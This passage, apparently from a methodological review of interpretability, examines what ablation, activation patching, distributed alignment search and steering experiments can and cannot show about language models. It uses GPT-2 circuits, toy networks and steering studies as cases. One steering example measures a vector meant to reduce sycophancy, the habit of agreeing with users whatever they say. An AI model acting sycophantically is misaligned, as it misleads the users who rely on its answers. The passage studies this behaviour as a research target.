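Randomly chosen heads make a weak comparison here. Rushing and Nanda found that a typical head contributes noticeably to the output on only a small share of words, so most random heads will contribute little on the test sentences, and ablating almost any active head would do more damage. Matching the comparison heads on damage to verb agreement would also be a mistake, because it would remove the difference the researcher is looking for. A head that fails the comparison may still compute number, since one head can have several functions, but this ablation is not evidence that it does.

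Another possibility is that the head passes along a result that earlier components worked out. For example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to the indirect object's name and raise its probability, but earlier heads determine which name they copy. Wang and colleagues ran names through the name movers' weights and found that these heads reproduced the name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they altered the signals that four earlier heads send to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the repeated name, "John". The researcher could test their own head in the same way, by changing what it receives from earlier components and checking whether it merely reproduces whatever arrives.

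The head might instead support some other computation that the task needs. GPT-2 small can find the indirect object only if it identifies which name occurs twice, and two of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit attend from the second occurrence to the first. They also do this in random sequences of words, which have no indirect object. Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of these heads, and of two others with a similar function, with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentences changed the position of the repeated name, the replacement had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the next stage of the circuit, compared with less than 8% when they changed the name but not its position. The heads' output evidently indicates where a repetition occurred.

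Two tests can expose a rival explanation of this kind. One uses a task that needs the supporting computation but not the target behaviour, such as the random sequences. The other uses a version of the target behaviour that doesn't need the supporting computation. For example, if the researcher's attention head tracks where a relative clause ends, removing it should impair the model's choice of verb after "The boy that holds the keys" but not after "The boy".

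On its own, the collapse in accuracy rules out only the possibility that the head's output makes no difference to the verb in these sentences. A probe could not have ruled that out, so the ablation is some progress. But the collapse is about as likely under the other accounts as under the claim, so the test has little severity against them. Joshi and colleagues are equally cautious about ablated circuits and edits that make a model refuse.

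### When removal changes nothing

The opposite error is to conclude that a component plays no part in a behaviour because removing it leaves the behaviour intact. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest case, a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one changes nothing, although the model uses both.

Wang and colleagues had met something similar in GPT-2 small. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, which averaged 3.56. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities, so this difference is the log-odds between the two names. They expected the model to fail when they removed all three name mover heads at once, but the difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the correct name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential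 "backup name mover heads". Four of these closely resembled name movers even before the removal, while the other four behaved in more varied ways.

Wang and colleagues included the backups in their circuit, then tested whether anything was still missing by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. They performed about equally when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

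McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked word when nothing else changes. They also ablated each layer using activations from 15 other prompts and let the later layers recompute their outputs. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to lower the logit by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on the ablated layer.

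After an ablation, another attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which ordinarily lower the logit of the preferred word, also responded, by lowering it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had added 1 to the logit would have lowered it by only about 0.3. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes this as overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

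Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads, rather than whole layers, in several families of models as they read ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair was common when the ablated head was in a later layer, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to a step with no obvious function in the task, in which a transformer divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's length before computing its output. Ablating a head usually shortens the state, so the division enlarges every contribution that remains. Zero ablation can distort this step badly. In a small model, zeroing one head that had been pushing up the correct word's logit sometimes raised that logit further.

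### Backups or counterweights?

Papers from 2026 give different accounts of what these later components do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as dormant backups. To find them, the researchers ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them removed. A backup should matter much more the second time. Ranking heads by this increase places a known backup in GPT-2 small above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance.

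Gong and colleagues also checked that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal harmed task performance, and in how far it shifted the model's output. When they removed those sets instead, the success rate fell to about 40%. This control is much more demanding than a random one, and the result is good evidence against general damage as the explanation.

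Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components oppose the ablated one in every run, so removing it only removes what they were opposing and doesn't activate a dormant backup. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carry slightly over half of the evidence for the answer. They moved those neurons in steps from their original value to the value for the opposite answer. A dormant backup should do nothing at first and then start to contribute, whereas a counterweight, which always opposes the neurons, should change in proportion to them. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 changed roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the results at three intervention strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

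This risky prediction succeeded, but only for directions selected because they promote words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test behaved as counterweights. The other three did not, so some backups may still be dormant in ordinary runs.

Independent evidence indicates that later layers counteract earlier ones even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 words and word fragments. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't account for the backup heads found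 there.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

Whichever account is right, a measured loss combines a component's own contribution with how later components respond to its removal. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect-object task, choosing the number of heads so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation but kept the responding heads at their ordinary values. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in logits.

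| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss when later heads respond | Loss when those heads are held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the ordinary ablation made the correct name slightly more likely. A researcher who saw only that result would have dismissed heads that were contributing 0.80 logits. The large model compensated much less, and Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they damaged the heads by storing their weights less precisely. These results show that the same ablation can be a far more sensitive test in one model than in another, but they all come from one templated task, so large models may not compensate less in general.

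The severity of an ablation as a test of the claim "this component is not involved" is the probability that it would have caused a visible loss if the component were involved. For the retrieval heads in the small model, that probability was close to zero. Testing more prompts would not have raised it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the effect that remains after the rest of the network has compensated. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, local influence on the output and ablation effect of zero, in which case no score computed from those measurements could tell them apart.

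An ablation can also miss a component's importance because it removes too little. The component in the numerical example supplies a constant that the model needs, but replacing the component with its mean changes nothing because the mean is that same constant. One of the usual unstated assumptions listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) is that ablation removes everything a model represents about the concept in question.

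A researcher who finds no loss of behaviour after an ablation can report that this replacement, on these prompts, did not change the behaviour. To argue that the component plays no part, she would have to repeat the ablation with the likely compensators removed or held fixed, and with a replacement that also removes any constant contribution from the component. Even then, the test would be severe only against the compensators she thought to include.

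## What else could explain a successful patch?

A model can fail for many reasons after an ablation removes information. A patch instead copies in specific information from another run, and the researcher predicts which answer will result. Suppose copying the state at "keys" from a run on "The keys" into the run on "The key" makes the model prefer "are", and the reverse copy makes it prefer "is". General damage is then an unlikely explanation because the patch works in both directions, as with Hao and Linzen's edits of singular and plural subjects.

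A whole-state patch, however, copies everything at that place, including the word's spelling and anything else that differs between the two inputs. Subspace patching seems more specific because it changes only the coordinate along the chosen direction. If the verb still flips, the researcher may be able to conclude that this coordinate carries the subject's number, depending partly on how they found the direction.

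### How DAS learns what to patch

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023. A network may spread one variable over many of the numbers in a state, in which case patching those numbers one at a time would miss it. The researcher starts with a hypothesised algorithm, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb that agrees with it", and DAS looks for a subspace that plays the part of one of the algorithm's variables. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, set out the procedure. For the subject's number, it has five steps:

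1. Choose a place in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Take a base and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out the correct answer if the variable had its source value and everything else stayed the same. For "The key" and "The keys", this counterfactual label is "are".
3. Multiply both states by a matrix W, which expresses them in new coordinates. Replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, then convert the result back.
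4. Let the run resume from the patched state. Adjust W so that the counterfactual label becomes more probable, keep the model's own weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs.
5. Test the final W on new pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the counterfactual label.

When k is 1 and the direction v has length one, the patched state is

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

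The number in brackets is the difference between the two runs along v, and the patch adds that much of v to the base state.

A probe finds a direction that separates singular from plural states, so a later patch along that direction can still fail, whereas DAS finds its direction by making the patch succeed. Step 4 favors any edit that produces the predicted answer, whether or not the model uses that direction in ordinary runs, and a state of 768 numbers gives the search many directions to choose from. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under some assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can align any algorithm with a network. Even a linear map leaves a lot of freedom. The new pairs in step 5 guard against a direction that works only on the training sentences, but not against one that works on every sentence even though the model doesn't use it in ordinary runs.

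### A dormant pathway in three numbers

A patch along a direction can change the output only if the base and source states differ along that direction and moving along it can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the network.

Their example is a network that copies its input. It takes an input x and computes three hidden numbers, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. Its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The signal travels through h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, so h1 is disconnected. It depends on h2, but h2 is zero for every input, so h2 is dormant.

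Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base state's coordinate along v is 1/√2 and the source state's is 5/√2. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base state.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
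| h3 alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| all three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v changes the output exactly as patching h3 does, although it leaves h3 at its base value. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h1, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to h2, which does affect the output. For every pair of inputs, the new output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, where x is the base input and x′ is the source input. The claim that v carries the signal would therefore pass on every held-out pair, so the test has zero severity against a dormant pathway of this kind.

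MLP blocks in a transformer have both ingredients. Each block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. So at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output, though the activations still vary along them from one input to another. The remaining dimensions can push the residual stream in any direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that if two attention heads communicate some property through the residual stream, any MLP block between them is likely to contain a direction that passes the patching test for that property, even if the block plays no part in the task.

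### The case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the indirect-object task. The layer 8 MLP block lies between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the name movers that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions for the name's position, one in this block's hidden activations and one in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

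The effect of each patch was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the difference between the correct name's logit and the repeated name's logit. A reduction of 100% means the two logits are equal on average, and a larger one means the repeated name's logit is higher on average. A negative reduction means the patch increased the difference in favor of the correct name.

| What they patched | In the MLP block | In the residual stream |
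|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, whereas copying all of the block's activations slightly strengthened it. Makelov and colleagues propose two checks for a dormant pathway. The first splits the direction into a part that the block's output matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the output, then repeats the patch with only the second part. If the direction is faithful, the effect should survive, but in the MLP block it fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The second check compares how much the model's activations vary along each part in ordinary runs. In the MLP block, the part mapped to zero separated the two kinds of sentence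 much better than the part that affects the output, as it would if the part that affects the output were dormant.

The residual-stream direction did much better. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the first check Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that the three main name movers ignore. Most of the effect remained. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to write the name's position also write to the learned direction. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but its training objective doesn't distinguish such a direction from one that activates a dormant pathway.

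In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added the change it produced to the output of the real block. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one trained in the real block. They found the same pattern with factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Learned MLP directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. In layers 20 to 35, such an intervention is nearly equivalent to a well-known method for editing facts that makes a small change to an MLP block's weights. This may explain why these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

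### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them, including Geiger, helped develop DAS, but Geiger is also listed as a co-author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

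Wu and colleagues object that the first check can reject a faithful direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part because the output, 2·h2 + h3, stays the same if h3 rises by 2 while h2 falls by 1. The disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

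That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch regains its full effect. So does a patch along the "illusory" direction, because a network with a single output reads only one direction, here (0, 2, 1), and the connected part of every other direction lies along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. With or without rescaling, the check fails to pick out the dormant pathway in the example that introduces it. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output matrix reads 768 dimensions.

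Wu and colleagues also argue that a disconnected part is not unusual. Real inputs produce only some of the possible states, and those states need not vary only along directions that later layers read. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely for having a disconnected part, but it doesn't explain why the effect of the MLP direction depended so heavily on that part when the effect of the residual-stream direction did not.

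They think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak in any case, because the learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers. Their own DAS experiments often reach much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in the model Alpaca, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that one component rarely flips an answer alone because several heads write the name's position into the residual stream. Three components with effects of nearly 50% would together be enough to flip one.

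Both sides agree that patching along the MLP direction changes the output, but they disagree about what this shows about the block. In the toy network, a patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and one along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. One can say either that h1 and h2 play no part in the computation or that they contain two signals that always cancel. Rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like h3, so the network's behaviour can't show which description is right. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their argument assumes MLP blocks and attention heads are meaningful units. They consider cancellation less likely in GPT-2 because it would have to occur in block after block. If it did, Wu and colleagues would regard it as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

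The choice between these descriptions matters less for the claim that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs. The most important evidence on that claim is the experiment with random weights, where DAS found a stronger direction in a block that had learned nothing than in the real block. Finding a direction in the real block is therefore hardly evidence that the block learned to carry the name's position. Wu and colleagues could still be right that the direction reveals something the network can be made to do.

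### When a part does more than the whole

Learned directions often have larger effects than whole-state patches. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole-state patch. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS's published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the training objective.

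Their argument begins with a simple approximation. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output (measured in log-odds) to each number in the state. To first order, meaning that curvature is ignored, adding an edit v to the state changes the output by w·v. A subspace patch adds only a part p of Δ and leaves out the remainder r, which is at right angles to it. Since Δ = p + r,

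w·Δ = w·p + w·r.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder would move the output in the opposite direction.

In one of their examples, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and chooses between "great" and "terrible". The total effect, T, is the change in log-odds when the researcher replaces the entire input. Copying the entire last state before the output has an effect of exactly T, because the output depends only on that state. The direction that DAS learned there had an effect of 3.0 T. To first order, the rest of the state's change must have an effect of −2.0 T.

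A state with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing the input moves the state by Δ = (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two numbers, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to Δ, adds about (0.854, 0.354) to the state and changes the output by 1.207. The remainder of Δ, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207. The patch has a larger effect than copying the whole state because it also changes the second number, which the change of input did not.

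If the output depends only on the second number, so that w = (0, 1), copying the whole state doesn't change the output. Patching along the halfway direction adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state, which changes the output by 0.5. This matches the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' example, since the first number is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Patching along a direction can therefore produce an effect when copying the whole state has none, or enlarge an effect that copying the whole state already has.

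How large the excess can get depends on θ, the angle between the average change of the state and the direction the output reads. If the output reads the same direction for every pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a maximum of about 3.3.

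The training objective determines how close DAS gets to this maximum. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows, until the counterfactual label has a probability of almost 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error, which increases with distance from T in either direction. They used the same starting directions and training pairs for both objectives, across 90 tasks and fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. With the squared error, its effect was typically within 3.0% of T.

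They found much the same inside the network, where copying the state at one word usually produces only part of T. In six small models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of place and task. Training with a squared error toward T also produced a larger effect than copying the whole state, but training toward the whole-state effect came close to matching it. This is strong evidence that the objective controls the size of the effect. A match with the whole-state effect is therefore no evidence for a direction that was trained to match it.

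Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect. The researcher

- measures the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect;
- reports the learned effect as a multiple of this and, if it is significantly above 1, doesn't count the excess as stronger evidence about that place;
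- doesn't take a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place if the whole state has no significant positive effect there.

The researcher also repeats the learned patch with attention frozen. Every head then attends to the same words as in the base run, but the patch can still change what a head copies from them. The table gives the effects, as multiples of T, for the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

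| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The whole-state effects suggest that "sweet" matters more than "cherished" at these layers, while a map of the learned effects alone would suggest the opposite. Most of the learned effect at "cherished" came from making later heads attend more to that word. The effect at "I" is typical of the 4,300 places where DAS changed the output but the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

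The check compares only the sizes of effects, so a wrong direction can pass if its effect is the right size. The illusory direction in the toy network would pass, since its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. A high ratio doesn't prove a direction wrong either. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole state, yet it has good independent support. The check is most useful where the whole state has no effect, as in GPT-2's MLP block. Even there, a null result doesn't rule out an effect that needs three or more regions together, because the whole-state measurement doesn't cover that case.

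### States the model never produces

After the illusory patch, the toy network's hidden numbers are (3, 2, 1). No input produces this state, because in ordinary runs h2 is zero and h1 equals h3. Grant and colleagues show that patches often create such divergent states. Suppose a model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, with one state at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Patching the first state's first coordinate into the second state gives (r, r), which is about 1.41 r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some will land outside the region of ordinary states for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

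Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in trained language models, using patches along an average difference, states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS. In each case, the edited states were further from ordinary states than two sets of ordinary states were from each other. Even small edits can have this effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a subspace patch never moves a state further than copying the whole state would.

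Divergence alone does not make a result misleading. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on the rest of the computation. For example, if a later layer multiplies the state by a matrix that maps some change to zero, that change can't affect what the layer computes. Divergence may also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, since an unusually large value with the right sign leads to the same result. Harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activates hidden pathways. These may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, and so seem to confirm the interpretation, or they may change behaviour the experiment did not measure.

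Whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim being tested. In the toy network, moving h1 to 3 is harmless because the output ignores h1. Moving h2 to 2 doesn't weaken the claim that one can control the output along this direction, but it undermines the claim that the network ordinarily uses the direction. The two movements are the same size, so a measure of distance from ordinary states wouldn't distinguish them. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty for divergence when training DAS. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, though they describe it as a first step. Because the method penalises all divergence, it may also discourage harmless edits. A patched state can also look ordinary even if the model doesn't use the direction.

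### What a successful patch excludes

If a whole-state patch at one word flips the verb in both directions, the state at that word can influence the verb, and general damage is unlikely to explain the flips. The researcher trained nothing, so optimization could not have found an edit that merely produces the desired verb. But the copied state may carry the number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's, and it may only relay a result that earlier layers computed. The patch may also activate a dormant pathway, because later layers combine the copied state with the base run's states at other words, and that combination may be abnormal even though the copied state is normal by itself. In one such case, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at two words of a film review in Pythia-410m, and the output changed by about 120% of the total effect of replacing the whole input.

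Copying a layer's states at every word would avoid the mixture, but the patch could not fail, because everything after that layer would be identical to the source run whatever mechanism the model used. Such a patch has no severity as a test against any rival explanation and is useful only as a reference for the size of other effects.

A learned patch tests a narrower claim but rules out fewer rival explanations. Success on held-out sentences makes it unlikely that the direction works only on the training sentences. If random directions of the same strength fail, the effect is probably not due to general disturbance either. Neither result does much to rule out a dormant pathway, because DAS will select one if it produces the right answers. A dormant pathway becomes less plausible if patching the whole state at the same place has an effect, the learned patch still works without the disconnected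 part, and known components write to the direction and read from it. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has this support but the MLP direction does not.

Researchers may also misidentify the property that a learned patch changes. CausalGym's agreement tasks pair sentences with different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister", so a direction learned from them might encode something about the noun other than its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, but they note that even these pairs can't separate number from some other feature of the plural form. Similarly, a patch learned only from pairs such as "The key" and "The keys" can't rule out the nearest-noun account.

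## What else could explain a successful steering experiment?

A patch takes its values from another run of the model, which usually limits how far it can move the state. In steering, the researcher adds the same vector to every run at a strength she chooses, which may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

### Building and adding a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used it to push chatbots towards or away from seven behaviours. One was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say. The procedure has four steps:

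1. Collect pairs of texts with the same prompt but opposite answers, such as one that agrees with the user's opinion and one that contradicts it.
2. Run the model on both texts in pair i and record its states at one layer, h_i⁺ for the sycophantic answer and h_i⁻ for the other.
3. Average the differences over all n pairs: v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).
4. In new runs, add αv to the state at that layer from the point where the answer begins. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so.

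Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair. It keeps the difference in sycophancy, along with any other consistent difference between the two answers.

Suppose the vector works, and the researcher concludes that it represents sycophancy and that the model uses it when deciding whether to agree. At least four rivals would predict the same result:

- Any push of that size would have the effect.
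- The vector directly raises the probability of certain output words, such as "yes" or the letter "A", whatever they mean in context.
- The effect comes from how she built the vector. Averaged differences between real states may be potent whatever the labels, or the pairs may differ consistently in something else, such as the length of the answer.
- The vector changes the behaviour without being the variable that the model normally uses, for instance by switching on a dormant pathway.

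A steering experiment can seem to succeed because the intervention has damaged the model's output in general. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, which they call a social event. They then added the probe's direction at every step while the model wrote new stories, and measured the share of social events. In Gemma-4-31B, steering strongly away from social events lowered their share by 13.9 percentage points, as expected, but steering equally strongly towards them also lowered it, by 11.7 points. The model that annotated the stories judged that the narrative had degenerated in 29 of the 30 stories steered away from social events and 22 of the 30 steered towards them. A researcher who had only steered away from social events could have mistaken the drop for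 confirmation of the interpretation.

### Why a random direction is a weak control

Researchers usually try to rule out general damage by adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the steering vector changes the behaviour more, they often describe its effect as specific to the concept.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.014 when d is 5,000. A random push of length 10 therefore moves the state by only about 0.14 along any particular direction that later layers use. If a steering vector has a larger effect than such a push, it does more than directions unrelated to it, but other directions might do just as well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*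 (2026) gives an example with vectors that make a model carry out simple word tasks. In a Qwen model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.544, against 0.175 for a random direction, but three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, against at most 0.085 for the comparisons.

Equal length is not equal dose either. A steering vector comes from differences between real states, and later layers tend to respond to such differences, whereas much of a random push may fall where they ignore it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measure dose by how much an edit disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text. Their measure, κ, is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the edit, and is zero if nothing changes. For a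 small push of strength c along a direction v,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each small change in the state. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.05 for a steering vector and 0.002 for a random direction (invented numbers). At a strength of 2, the doses are 0.1 and 0.004. The random direction would need a strength of 10 to disturb unrelated text as much as the steering vector does, so its failure at a strength of 2 would say little about direction.

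Random directions can also have sizeable effects. Jung and colleagues' method worked better in OLMo-3.1-32B, where the experiment used 100 stories per condition and included one random direction at right angles to the probe's. The table gives the change in the share of social events, in percentage points. Steering strengths are multiples of the coordinate's ordinary standard deviation.

| Direction added | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
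|---|---|---|
| towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

Steering along a random direction had about a quarter of the effect of steering away from social events. The steering effects at a strength of 16 are still large when measured against this random condition, at +23.7 and −17.8 points, and their opposite signs are hard to explain as damage to the model. But one random direction can't show how much such effects vary, and another might have changed the share by more or with the opposite sign.

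### Matching the dose

In a much larger comparison, Luo and colleagues built a vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and tested it on 128 questions with two possible answers. The score was the difference between the two answers' logits, and the vector raised it by 4.23 on average. For each direction they tested, they searched for a strength that gave a κ between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They did not use the sycophancy scores in this search, so they could not tune a strength to make a direction look better or worse.

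They compared the vector with three families of null directions, which are directions built without the property under test:

- *Random directions* keep nothing from the original vector.
- *Subspace directions* are random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They are a control for the possibility that any push along a prominent direction would work.
- *Sign-randomised directions* use the same pairs and the same averaging, but a coin toss decides for each pair whether to reverse the difference. They are a control for the possibility that the procedure produces potent vectors whatever the labels.

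Luo and colleagues drew 320 null directions from each family. They had first planned to draw 100, but calculated that with so few, the result could not meet their significance threshold of 0.01 even if no null direction beat the vector.

| Null family | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
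| subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

If the steering vector were just another random direction, it would have only a 1 in 321 chance of raising the score more than all 320 random directions did, so this test has a severity of 0.997 against that explanation. The random directions still raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the vector's effect, so disturbing this model arbitrarily tends to make it look less sycophantic. But reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90, which suggests that arbitrary disturbance caused little of the original effect.

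The vector failed against the sign-randomised family. Four of those nulls exceeded it, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156, above the threshold. Luo and colleagues had also required in advance that the vector do better than the nulls on the questions where it did worst, and it failed to do so against all three families. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the score the wrong way by at least 1.5. They had not measured how easily a genuine vector could fail this second requirement, so they describe the overall verdict as a failure to establish specificity rather than evidence against it.

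A steering vector can meet all the requirements. In a later experiment with 512 items and 999 draws per family, a vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But none of the passes remained secure once Luo and colleagues allowed for slight departures from the assumption that the labels within a pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

### Null directions that resemble the vector

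The sign-randomised directions did so well because many of them still pointed roughly the same way as the steering vector. The four that beat it had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with the steering vector.

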